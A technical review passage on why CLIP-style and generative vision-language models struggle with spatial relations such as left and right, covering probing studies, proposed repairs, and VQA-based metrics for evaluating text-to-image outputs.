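A model has few chances to learn these relations from its training data. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. After they removed uses such as "under $25", common spatial prepositions such as "under" and "left of" appeared in only 0.2% of the captions. At that rate, a batch of 32,768 captions would include about 66 with a spatial preposition, spread over different objects and relations.

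People have good reasons to leave such words out. Someone describing a whole photograph is more likely to write "a cluttered kitchen" than to mention that a fork is to the left of a knife. Houses are normally above water, so a caption doesn't need to say so, and writing "next to" avoids having to choose between the viewer's left and the subject's.

Even when captions contain spatial words, the words often don't help. One caption describes star trails above and below the celestial equator, which is not obvious in the picture. Another quotes a joke about a bus "right behind you", but the image contains no bus. Other captions use "left" from the point of view of a person in the photograph rather than the viewer's, so the same word can describe opposite arrangements.

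Kamath and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by further training CLIP on four million LAION captions that contained spatial prepositions. Its What'sUp score rose from 31.0% to 33.1%. When they also added a false version of each caption with the preposition reversed, as in NegCLIP, the score fell to 29.3%. The training loss stayed near 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the false captions. They concluded that CLIP could narrow the choice to the true caption and its reversal but couldn't learn which was right. But guessing evenly between two captions would give a loss of about 0.7, so the loss of 5.0 may partly reflect a training run that went badly.

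Cleaner data did not solve the problem either. When the researchers trained CLIP on 300,000 examples, half of them spatial captions built from labelled photographs, its accuracy on similar photographs rose by an average of 14.6 points, but its accuracy on What'sUp fell to 26.7%, close to chance. The model had probably learned something about where objects usually appear in photographs, which does not help with unusual arrangements such as a dog standing on a table.

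A shortage of spatial captions therefore can't be the whole explanation. *Discarded or Unreachable?* trained CLIP models from scratch, and they too did no better than chance at telling left from right, even when every caption stated a true relation.

### What each encoder knows separately

A bag-of-words result could mean that CLIP's encoders discard the arrangement, or that both keep it but record it differently, so that comparing their vectors doesn't reveal it. Koishigarina and colleagues distinguished between these two possibilities for colours.

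They made computer-generated pictures of two shapes, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, and confirmed that CLIP could hardly tell the right caption from one with the colours swapped. It scored 58%, where chance is 50%. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a single vector, to name the colour of each shape, with one probe for the cube, another for the sphere, and so on. They tested the probes on combinations of coloured shapes that were absent from training.

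The probes were right 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the caption vector. Random guessing among eight colours would be right 12.5% of the time, but a better baseline is about 56%, the accuracy of a probe that could detect which two colours were present but not which shape had which. CLIP's vectors clearly contain information about which colour belongs to which shape. Accuracy from the image vector fell in crowded scenes, from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many.

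If the information is in both vectors, a small correction might make it usable. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and learned one matrix A, which they applied to the caption vector v before comparing it with the image vector u:

s = u · (Av)

Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95%.

Training on ordinary batches of the same pictures, without swapped captions, also gave 95%. With only three shapes and eight colours, an ordinary batch already contains many captions that name the same shapes in different colours. Such captions are rare in COCO, and there the swapped captions made a large difference. For a smaller CLIP model, the matrix gave 82% on ARO's relation test when trained with swapped captions and 59% when trained without them. Unmodified CLIP scored 63% in the same study. Both results fit the explanation from the loss well.

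They also bear on image generators. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had suggested that generators using CLIP's text encoder get relations wrong because the encoder doesn't record word order. But the caption vector does record at least which colour goes with which object.

Koishigarina and colleagues put spatial relations outside the scope of their study. A matrix trained on colours left CLIP's performance on a spatial test about the same, but performance improved when they trained the matrix on spatial data. A separate test is needed to determine whether an image vector records left and right as reliably as it records colours.

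### The argument that no shared space can work

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no amount of training can fix a model of CLIP's type, because single vectors compared by their angle cannot represent objects correctly while also representing attributes, spatial relations or negation.

The argument begins with a picture of two objects, x and y. Its vector should match the word for x and the word for y, and match no other object's word. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that does this best and find that it lies midway between the vectors of the two objects alone:

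i(x, y) = (i(x) + i(y)) / |i(x) + i(y)|

They then treat an attribute as a small addition to an object's vector, so a red cube is mostly "cube" plus a little "red". A red cube and a blue sphere then add up to cube + red + sphere + blue. A blue cube and a red sphere give the same sum, so the two pictures get the same vector.

To represent spatial relations, Kang and colleagues allow each picture's vector a small extra component, e, that records the arrangement of the objects. They consider three pictures of the same two objects. Picture 1 shares the objects' location in the frame with picture 2, and their relation to each other with picture 3. Its extra component should therefore resemble both of the others, so e₁ · e₂ and e₁ · e₃ should both be positive. But when Kang and colleagues work out the best vector for each picture, e₂ and e₃ point in exactly opposite directions, so if one product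 is positive, the other must be negative.

The proof's weak point is that it requires the vector that maximises a particular sum of scores, while the stated requirement is only that a picture of a mug and a knife should match "mug" better than it matches "sofa". Many vectors meet that requirement, including some that could also encode how the objects are arranged. Information about arrangement disappears because the proof chooses the maximising vector. The derivation also assumes one representative image per concept and object vectors that roughly cancel out when added together.

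The results of Koishigarina and colleagues also count against the strong claim by Kang and colleagues that neither retraining CLIP nor re-projecting its vectors can give the missing properties. Applying one matrix, which is a re-projection, brought colour matching to 95% in simple scenes, and retraining CLIP on the same pictures brought it to 100%. Probes could tell red cubes with blue spheres from blue cubes with red spheres, which would be impossible if the two had the same vectors.

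There may still be a trade-off, because the matrix slightly lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming single objects, and a fixed-length vector has to divide its capacity among everything in the picture. Kang and colleagues' experiments on spatial relations are also more persuasive than the proof. When they trained CLIP further on computer-generated scenes with objects to the left of, to the right of, above or below each other, its What'sUp score fell from 30.5% to 25.5%, which is at chance. A small network that learned to score the same image and caption vectors was also at chance, with 25.4%.

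Accuracy rose only when they stopped compressing the caption and the image into one vector each. Their alternative compares each word of the caption with each patch of the image to produce a grid of match scores. It replaces the rows for words such as "left" with fixed codes, and a small network then reads the grid. Using frozen CLIP encoders and about 20,000 training examples, this method scored 63.7% on What'sUp, which is twice CLIP's score but far below human accuracy. The improvement shows that the patch vectors contain usable information about position.

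### How far this applies to generative VLMs

A generative VLM learns mainly by predicting text. For a caption or answer with words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, image).

This removes the need for a rival caption. If the text reads "a mug to the left of a knife", a model that cannot see the arrangement has to divide its probability between "left" and "right", and it incurs a penalty of about 0.7 on that word regardless of what else is in the batch.

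Training to predict text still rewards a model for learning spatial relations only when the text mentions them and the model can't guess them from the other words. If a sentence mentions a dog and a table, for example, the model can guess "under" without using the image.

The 2023 results showed little sign that training a model to predict text helps. CoCa, trained both to match captions to images and to write them, scored 29.4% on What'sUp, slightly below CLIP. But Kamath and colleagues scored it by how well it matched captions to images, so the result is weak evidence about what it could have written.

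Kang and colleagues' geometric argument doesn't apply directly to a generative VLM, which usually receives many patch vectors and processes them together with the question. But the findings on colour suggest that such a model could still fail if its language model doesn't learn to use the information in the image encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLaVA-1.5 did poorly at finding an object defined by a combination of features, such as a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. When they ran a similar test on the image vector from the same type of CLIP encoder, a linear probe was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture.

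More recent results are mixed. In tests by Song and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral sometimes gave the same answer after two objects had swapped places. Matching by objects alone would produce this, but so would a bias towards one direction word. However, five of the ten VLMs they tested got every simple drawn scene right, which a model that ignored arrangement could not have done.

Contrastive models have not made the same progress. *Discarded or Unreachable?* tested ten of them in 2026, including three versions of SigLIP 2, on a collection of 118,287 photographs. Each model had to score a photograph with the requested left-right arrangement higher than one with the same kinds of object in the opposite arrangement. Their accuracies were between 51% and 53%, so a CLIP-style match score is still almost useless for checking whether a generated mug is on the correct side of a knife.

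## Where left and right are lost inside a model

A contrastive model may score at chance on left and right because its image vector doesn't record which object is on which side, or because the vector contains this information but comparison with a caption's vector doesn't pick it up. Adding more information to the vector could fix the first failure but not the second, which needs a different way of reading the vector. *Discarded or Unreachable?*, by Mahdi Mostajabdaveh and Zirui Zhou, tested ten contrastive models and found both failures, on different kinds of pictures.

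These models pool an image's patch vectors into a single vector, for instance by averaging them. To score how well a caption matches the image, they compare the caption with only this pooled vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call it a pooling failure when the patch vectors record left and right but the pooled vector does not, and an access failure when the pooled vector does record them but the match score doesn't depend on that information.

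### The mirror-odd part of an image vector

Mirroring a photograph exchanges left and right and changes little else. If z(I) is the pooled vector of an image I, and z(FI) is that of its mirror image, z(I) can be split into two parts:

z⁺ = ½(z(I) + z(FI))

z⁻ = ½(z(I) − z(FI))

The part z⁺ is the same for the image and its mirror image. The mirror-odd part, z⁻, changes sign. Since z(I) = z⁺ + z⁻ and z(FI) = z⁺ − z⁻, taking the dot product of each with any fixed vector w gives

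w · z(I) − w · z(FI) = 2 (w · z⁻).

The z⁺ terms cancel, so the two scores can differ only because of the mirror-odd part. This holds for any w, including a caption's vector.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a mug left of a knife has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and its mirror image has (0.8, −0.6). Then z⁺ is (0.8, 0) and z⁻ is (0, 0.6). A caption with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.8 with both pictures, although their vectors differ. A caption with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 1.0 with the original and 0.28 with the mirror image. In real models the mirror-odd part, z⁻, is much smaller, at about 5% of the whole vector's length.

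### Clean photographs: recorded but out of reach

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou first used 206 What'sUp photographs, in pairs that show an object to the left and to the right of the same table or chair. They trained linear probes to predict the relation from the image vectors. Removing z⁺ and keeping only z⁻ raised the probes' accuracy for all ten models, from a range of 65% to 94% on the whole vector to a range of 77% to 99%.

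In a further test with ordinary captions, ten models each scored a photograph and its mirror image against one caption. The image that fitted the caption should have scored higher. The raw results can mislead, because some models tend to score unmirrored photographs higher whatever the caption. DFN-B, for example, scored the original higher 63.1% of the time with the correct caption and 62.1% of the time with the opposite one. After correction for this bias, all ten models had an accuracy between 47% and 51%.

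Better wording did not solve the problem. The best of 22 ways of phrasing the relation scored between 48% and 56%, depending on the model. Even after a search through a million captions per model, nine of the ten models stayed near chance. For the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, the search found a pair of captions that reached a median of 67.8% on photographs not used in the search. One of those captions had an ungrammatical opening, "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side".

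The geometry of the vectors explains why captions fail. Let δ be the difference between the vectors of the "left" and "right" captions, and Δμ the difference between the average image vectors of "left" and "right" photographs. If Σ describes how the image vectors scatter around their averages, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the expected accuracy is

P(correct) = Φ( δ · Δμ / (2 √(δᵀΣδ)) ).

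When δ is at right angles to Δμ, the numerator is zero and the accuracy is 50%, however far apart the two groups of photographs are. In all ten models, the captions' left-right direction was almost at right angles to the direction that best separated the photographs. The formula's predictions of left-right accuracy were off by 1.6 percentage points on average. Replacing δ with the best possible direction raises the predicted accuracy to 93.5%.

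This is good evidence of an access failure, but What'sUp makes the probe's task easier than it sounds. The table or chair is always near the centre of the frame, and only the smaller object moves. The smaller object's side of the frame gives the answer for 101 of the 102 pairs checked. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou acknowledge that the vector could record the position of one object without recording how the two objects are arranged. On the more cluttered photographs of Visual Spatial Reasoning, probes of the whole vector scored only 48% to 53%.

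### Composites: pooling loses which object is where

To remove the single-object cue, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them in pairs onto a plain background. Each pair appears in four arrangements, with the first object to the right of, below, to the left of or above the second. The left and right versions use the same two positions with the objects swapped, so a model that detects only that there is something on each side can't tell the two versions apart.

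Probes on the pooled vectors identified whether a pair was arranged horizontally or vertically with 99.8% to 100% accuracy, but which object was on which side with only 46% to 59% accuracy. On the full four-way choice, they scored 48% to 51%, which is the accuracy expected from knowing the axis and guessing between its two directions.

A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find, so the researchers also tried small neural networks and two other kinds of nonlinear classifier. Only one of 80 tests exceeded 60% accuracy, reaching 61.3%. Weak classifiers probably don't explain the low scores, because the same classifiers recovered an artificial label, planted in the same vectors at a matching strength, at least 97.8% of the time. Blurred photographic backgrounds did not restore the information either.

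The patch vectors of these composites do contain the relation. A simple calculation on them, described below, got the four-way choice right 81% to 99% of the time. Why pooling loses this relation is an open question, since in the earlier colour result CLIP's pooled vector did record which shape had which colour.

### A repair that weights patches by position

The repair recomputes the arrangement from the patches. Let pⱼ be the vector of patch j, and xⱼ its horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. For each image, the method stores a position-weighted average of the N patches:

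X = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ pⱼ

Let t(A) be the vector for "a photo of A". The product X · t(A) is negative when the patches that match A are mostly on the left, and positive when they are mostly on the right. The spatial score for "A to the left of B" is therefore X · (t(B) − t(A)).

Take an invented picture with four patches, a mug in the leftmost and a knife in the rightmost.

| Position of the patch | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
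|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with "mug" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Match with "knife" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For the mug, the weighted average is (−0.675 − 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.075) / 4 = −0.15. For the knife, it is +0.15. The spatial score for "a mug to the left of a knife" is therefore 0.15 − (−0.15) = 0.30. Swapping the objects changes the score to −0.30. A plain average is 0.3 for both words in both pictures, so it doesn't distinguish one picture from the other.

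The full method scales X to length 1 and adds its score to the ordinary match score, with a weight set from unlabelled images. It uses vertical positions in the same way for "above" and "below". The method needs no training, and a query that names no relation keeps its ordinary match score. The relation word now only determines which name to subtract from which, so the misaligned caption vectors no longer matter.

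The table compares the three ways of reading the relation across the ten models.

| Method | Left or right, clean photographs | Four arrangements, composites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe on the pooled vector | 77–99% | 48–51% |
| Ordinary match with a caption | 47–51% | 25–31% |
| Position-weighted patches | 89–99% | 81–99% |
| Blind guessing | 50% | 25% |

The probe on clean photographs reads z⁻.

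With ordinary scoring, accuracy on left and right was 51% to 53% on the collection of 118,287 photographs. The repair raised it to 81–96%, and raised accuracy on "above" and "below" from 50–53% to 78–93%. In a harder test, each model had to rank the correct photograph above 20 others that showed the same kinds of object the wrong way round. Models did this for about 5% of left-right queries, the chance rate, before the repair and for 37% to 75% afterwards.

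These gains depend on knowing the two objects and the relation in advance. When a simple program extracted them from freely worded queries, average left-right accuracy fell from 87.4% to 62.8%, mostly because the program could interpret only 37% of the queries. The repair also made ordinary caption search worse. On COCO captions where the program found a relation, the share of searches that ranked the correct image first fell from 29–53% to 19–30%. In an open search, the added spatial score can outweigh the evidence about what the picture contains.

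Mostajabdaveh and Zhou list other limits. The method assigns each named object one location, so it can't properly handle a picture with several mugs. It also needs access to the patch vectors, which some commercial services don't provide. The diagnosis relies on mirroring and on rotating the arrangement, so it covers left, right, above and below but not "in front of" or "behind".

### Retraining with spatial captions

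If captions point in the wrong direction, training on spatial captions might correct this, but an experiment by Mostajabdaveh and Zhou suggests that it doesn't happen easily. They trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated images, and the models stayed at chance. The share of captions that stated a relation made no difference to accuracy, and models whose captions named relations at random did no worse.

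The caption encoder had barely learned to separate "left" from "right". Even when all captions stated a true relation, the cosine similarity between the "left" and "right" vectors was 0.987, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The two words occur in nearly identical contexts, and the contrastive loss seldom forces a model to tell them apart.

A further experiment added that pressure by putting each image in the same batch as its mirror image, whose caption had "left" and "right" exchanged. Across three training runs, accuracy was between 47% and 53%, compared with 40% to 49% when the mirrored copies were in other batches. Probes could still recover left and right from these models' image vectors about 71% of the time on average, so the models had learned something about position. The experiment shows that putting both captions in the same batch is not always enough to teach a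 model to match them to the correct images. It used only 65,536 training pairs, however, so the method might still work at a larger scale.

Extra training of an existing CLIP model also failed. Three versions, including one with swapped captions in the style of NegCLIP, scored between 48.5% and 51.5%. Hoehing and colleagues had a small success in an earlier experiment, where they trained CLIP on artificial scenes paired with their left-right swaps. Accuracy on a different test rose from 49% to between 56% and 57%.

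### A small model that does learn left and right

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, got a clear positive result with much simpler material. They trained small image and text encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss. Each "image" is a row of ten cells, all empty except for one or two that contain a number standing for an object. Captions take the form "17 is on the left of 19". They left five objects out of the two-object training examples. When training included enough different objects, the models chose the right caption for new pairs made from those five. Adding more arrangements of the same objects made little difference.

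The researchers then reduced each encoder to a single layer to find out how it worked. The image encoder has one extra vector that collects information from all the cells through attention. In attention, each cell gets a score, and a higher score means that it contributes more to the result. Each cell's vector is the sum of an object part E and a position part P, so the attention scores contain four products:

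(E + P) W (E + P)ᵀ = EWEᵀ + EWPᵀ + PWEᵀ + PWPᵀ

Here W is a learned matrix. In models that had learned the relation, the second term changed steadily from one end of the row to the other. In one of the four heads (sets of attention weights), the scores rose towards the right, and that head usually drew most on the right-hand object, whichever object it was. The other heads gave more weight to the left-hand one. The summary vector could therefore record which object came from which side. Removing this term reduced accuracy to about 50%, although the model could still identify which objects were present.

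In these first experiments, every two-object caption used "left", so the text encoder only had to track the order of the names. When captions used both "left" and "right", a one-layer text encoder identified the correct objects but could not reliably pick the two captions that described their arrangement. Adding a second layer solved this. The mechanism also appeared in images of 4 × 4 cells, where accuracy on new pairs reached 98%.

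Both studies can be right, because Yamamoto and colleagues show what this kind of model can learn, while the retraining experiments show what it failed to learn from natural photographs. The artificial images contain only objects and positions, so the model has few other clues to use. Captions also often compete with their exact reverse during training. With 15 objects there are 210 ordered pairs, so a batch of 50 contains the reverse of a given caption about one time in five. The test images are also of the same kind as the training images.

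That last difference may matter a great deal, because a model can learn to tell left from right in one kind of picture without learning to do so in others. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also trained small networks to tell left from right using the patch vectors of 47,000 composites. Given the patches' coordinates, these networks were right at least 98% of the time on new composites, but 29 of the 30 versions scored between 45% and 59% on What'sUp photographs.

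In the artificial task, a shared space represents both objects and spatial relations, at least for 20 objects. This also counts against the strict form of the argument by Kang and colleagues that a shared space can't represent both.

### Where generative VLMs get position from

A generative VLM works from many patch vectors rather than one pooled vector. It could get an object's position from the position code that the vision encoder gives each patch, or from the order of the image vectors and their position codes inside the language model. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these sources by changing the position codes while keeping the pixels the same.

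Researchers gave each image patch in the vision encoder the horizontal position code it would have in a mirrored image. If a model takes left and right from these codes, it should answer as though the picture had been mirrored. One model from each of the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families did so on 84.3% to 93.2% of left-right questions from CV-Bench, a general test of vision. Mirroring the horizontal position codes inside the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of answers, on questions that the models got right for both the original and the mirrored picture without this change.

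The high figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because there are only two possible answers and any disturbance that changes an answer produces the mirrored one. Shifting the codes by half the width of the grid also flipped most answers. Random rearrangements of the codes give a better comparison. The share of answers that flipped was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the rearrangement reversed the order of the two objects than when it preserved it. So the models follow the objects' order in the vision encoder's codes, but scrambling the codes also causes errors by itself.

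Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* by swapping internal activations between images. In one experiment, a model had to name the colour of one of three squares in a row. The researchers replaced its activations at the last word of the question with those from a run on another image, where the answer was the third square. Swapping activations in the early layers had no effect. In layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2-VL-7B, the swap made the model name the colour of the third square in the original image, and from layer 23 onwards it made the model name the colour from the other image. So the model first works out which place in the row it needs, and then looks up the colour.

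Probes showed that the vision encoder already supplies this order. The order can also be read from patches of empty background, which contain information about the objects above or below them in the picture. The language model can work out the order itself, but this matters mainly when the encoder's version is weak or missing. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues amplified the encoder's spatial signal across all patches, this corrected up to 55% of wrong answers about COCO photographs. In those cases the information had reached the language model but was too weak to decide the answer, which resembles an access failure.

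Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, shuffled the image vectors before they entered the language model of LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 points on four general tests, and they concluded that the model treats an image as an unordered bag of vectors. But shuffling doesn't erase the arrangement, because each vector can still carry its original position from the vision encoder. The tests were also undemanding, since models retrained with a single vector for the whole image lost at most 8.5 points.

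Token order may still matter more in LLaVA than in newer models. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* attributes LLaVA's spatial errors partly to flattening the image into a one-dimensional sequence. Cui, Yang and colleagues cite a finding that shuffling the tokens sharply lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on an artificial test without the usual shortcuts.

Qi and colleagues proposed another cause, the length of the image vectors. In LLaVA-1.5 these are typically 10 to 100 times as long as word vectors. The attention score between a query vector q and a key vector k of dimension d is

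|q| |k| cos φ / √d,

where φ is the angle between them after the language model has applied its position codes. Long image vectors produce extreme scores, so the model learns to turn down its attention to the image, which also weakens the effect of position. To test this, the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5 with image vectors scaled to the length of word vectors. Accuracy on artificial scenes of coloured shapes rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. Adding information from the middle layers of the vision encoder raised it to 64.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the language model better spatial information. Questions about relative position remained hard, with scores of 41% to 51% even after both changes.

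### Attention to the image

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, examined where LLaVA-1.5 directs its attention. Image vectors make up about 90% of its input on What'sUp questions but get only about 10% of the attention. Accuracy depended on whether the attention fell on the objects in the question, and increasing attention to the whole image did not improve it. In one middle layer, the overlap between attention and the objects separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.948, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

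The AdaptVis method changes a model's attention without retraining the model. It multiplies the attention scores of all image patches by a number α. If one patch scores 1 higher than another, it normally gets 2.7 times as much attention. With α = 2 it gets 7.4 times as much, and with α = 0.5 only 1.6 times as much. AdaptVis uses an α above 1 to sharpen the attention when the model is confident in its first answer, and an α below 1 to spread it more evenly when the model is not.

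| Test | Model | Before | With AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, tables and chairs | LLaVA-1.5 | 60.3% | 84.9% |
| What'sUp, tables and chairs | LLaVA-1.6 | 48.2% | 98.2% |
| What'sUp, two small objects | LLaVA-1.6 | 63.0% | 73.4% |
| COCO photographs with two objects | LLaVA-1.6 | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| Visual Spatial Reasoning | LLaVA-1.6 | 58.8% | 62.7% |

LLaVA-1.6's 50-point gain required no change to the model's weights. The share of opposing pairs with both answers right also rose, from 37.6% to 78.8%, so giving one answer more often can't explain the gain. The model already had most of the information it needed for these photographs. But gains on everyday photographs were much smaller, and the best settings varied with the images and the wording of the question. Chen and colleagues chose the settings using labelled examples, which someone checking a new generator's pictures may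 not have.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that VLMs from several major families often attend to the relevant part of an image and still answer wrongly. One possible reason is that the model does not use the question to decide which object to measure from, even if it has located both. In most of the remaining errors that Cui, Yang and colleagues analysed, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question asked about, so it would answer "left" both for the mug relative to the knife and for the knife relative to the mug. Better use of the information a model already has can help. When the researchers swapped components between SpatialLadder, a spatially trained model, and its original version, they traced the improvement to the language model and not to the vision encoder.

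## How visual question answering scores a generated image

Researchers used to check generated images mainly with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt. Because CLIP does no better than chance at telling left from right, CLIPScore can't show whether a generator put the mug on the correct side of the knife. It is also poor at counting, as *FAGER* (2026) notes. Its values are hard to interpret because a score of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art, as *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) points out. A single score also doesn't show which part of the prompt the generator got wrong.

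Another early approach was to have a model caption the picture and compare the caption with the prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *TIFA* that a captioning model may leave out important details. For example, "A mug and a knife on a table" is a good caption however the two objects are arranged.

Visual question answering avoids this problem by asking about the detail directly. Most methods split the prompt into questions, have a VLM answer each one from the picture, and combine the answers into a score.

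### Splitting the prompt

In TIFA, the language model GPT-3 writes the questions and their expected answers. It receives 15 worked examples and a new prompt, lists the prompt's elements, and writes two questions about each. If the picture is faithful, the answer to one should be "yes" and the answer to the other should be the element itself. For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the element "next to" gives "Is the dog next to the ocean?" and "Is the dog next to or in the ocean?" A text-only model then answers every question from the prompt, and TIFA drops those where the two models' answers differ. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found only 7 unreasonable.

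A VLM answers the N remaining questions from the picture. If mᵢ is 1 when its answer to question i is the expected one and 0 otherwise, the score is the share of expected answers:

TIFA = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ

Cho and colleagues found two faults in this kind of question set. Some questions repeat others, so one part of the prompt counts twice. Other questions no longer make sense after an earlier answer. For example, a judge may answer that there is no motorcycle in the picture and then answer that the motorcycle is blue.

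Their method, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), has a language model break the prompt into facts that it can't divide further. For "a mug to the left of a knife", these are the presence of each object and the relation between them. The language model turns each fact into a yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on others. Here the relation question depends on both object questions. If the answer to either is "no", DSG skips the relation question. Counting a skipped question as zero, the score is

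DSG = (1/N) Σᵢ ( mᵢ × Πⱼ mⱼ ),

where j runs over the questions that question i depends on. Suppose a picture contains a mug but no knife, and the judge wrongly answers "yes" to the relation question. The plain share of "yes" answers is 2/3, while DSG gives 1/3. The rule makes no difference to a picture with the objects swapped, because both objects are present.

In a manual check on 30 prompts, 97.5% of DSG's questions were free of duplicates, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

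*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Gecko, a method meant to stop language models from overlooking parts of a prompt or inventing details. The language model first marks every word in the prompt that a picture could show, then writes a question for each. A second model estimates whether each question and its expected answer follow from the prompt, and Gecko discards those that clearly don't.

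*Evaluating the Evaluators* describes two methods, DA Score and B-VQA, whose questions cover objects and their attributes but not relations. A picture with the mug and knife swapped would pass both.

### One question for the whole prompt

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, did away with splitting. Their method, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question and uses the probability that the VLM gives to the answer "yes":

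VQAScore = P( "yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." )

The probability a VLM gives to "yes" carries more information than its one-word answer. The VLM will usually answer "yes" whether that probability is 0.55 or 0.98, but at 0.55 it gives almost as much probability to other answers.

Lin and colleagues used VQAScore with existing VLMs and also trained their own, CLIP-FlanT5. In LLaVA-1.5, the image vectors come before the question, so the question can't affect how the model processes them. In CLIP-FlanT5, the image and the question can influence each other. Lin and colleagues tested both models on Winoground, the matching test with reordered captions. CLIP-FlanT5 matched all the images and captions correctly on 57.3% of its simpler spatial items, compared with 47.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and 8.5% for CLIPScore. The two VLMs also contain different language models,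 so the order of image and question may not explain the gap between them.

### A probability for each element

Soft-TIFA asks a question about each element of a prompt and scores the image using the probability the model gives to each correct answer. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for a benchmark of 800 prompts built from templates. Each prompt has 3 to 10 elements, which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. Because the prompts follow templates, the questions can too, so no language model has to write them.

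The judge gives a probability pᵢ to the expected answer to question i. Soft-TIFA combines these in one of two ways:

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements that are right. The geometric mean is closer to a judgment of whether the image matches the whole prompt, because one very low probability lowers it sharply. In an example from the study, the generator Flux.1-dev made an image from the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The judge gave 0.99 to five of the seven expected answers, including the one about position, but almost zero to both counts. The arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

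Gecko also uses graded answers. For each question, it divides the VLM's score for the expected answer by the sum of its scores for all the possible answers, then averages the results. An expected answer that scores only slightly higher than the alternatives therefore adds less than one that scores much higher.

### The mug and the knife, worked through

The following numbers are illustrative. The prompt is "a mug to the left of a knife", but the picture is a mirror image of what it should be, with the mug on the right. The judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 for the mug, 0.95 for the knife and 0.55 for the relation. The arithmetic mean is

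(0.98 + 0.95 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.83,

and the geometric mean is

(0.98 × 0.95 × 0.55)^(1/3) = 0.80.

With a pass mark of 0.5, the wrong picture passes on either score. If the method counts only "yes" answers, the picture gets full marks, because all three probabilities are above 0.5. VQAScore would also pass it if the judge gave the whole prompt the same probability as it gives the relation.

The table adds the correct picture, and a second judge that can see the arrangement.

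| Judge | Picture | Probability for the relation | Share of "yes" answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to arrangement | Mug on the right (wrong) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Blind to arrangement | Mug on the left (correct) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Sees the arrangement | Mug on the right (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

A model that can't tell how objects are arranged gives an image and its mirror image the same score. Distinguishing them requires a better answer to the question about the spatial relation, because no pass mark or method of averaging can separate the two images.

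An image with the wrong spatial relation may still score well even if the judge answers the relation question correctly. With both objects present, the arithmetic mean in this example can't fall below 0.64, whatever the judge answers about the relation. The geometric mean falls below 0.5 only if the relation's probability is below about 0.13.

### How well the scores agree with people

The first evidence for these methods came from judge models that are now old. Hu and colleagues tested TIFA on 800 pictures that five generators made from 160 prompts. People rated how well each picture matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with TIFA and 0.33 with CLIPScore, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely. This is only weak evidence about spatial relations, because raters were told to treat objects as more important than relations.

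Hu and colleagues also had people answer 1,029 of TIFA's questions. The best judge model, mPLUG, matched their answers 84.5% of the time. When mPLUG's answer lowered an image's score, the error was in the image in more than three quarters of cases. That breakdown doesn't cover cases where the judge approves something the generator got wrong, which is the mistake that a judge biased toward answering yes mostly makes.

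The benefit of better questions depended on the judge. Using DSG's questions instead of TIFA's raised the correlation with the same human ratings from 0.43 to 0.57 when Google's PaLI was the judge, but lowered it slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44, with InstructBLIP. Wiles and colleagues added Gecko's changes to TIFA one at a time and measured the correlation with human ratings on one of their two prompt sets. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with more complete questions, to 0.42 with graded answers, and to 0.51 after the filter removed invented questions.

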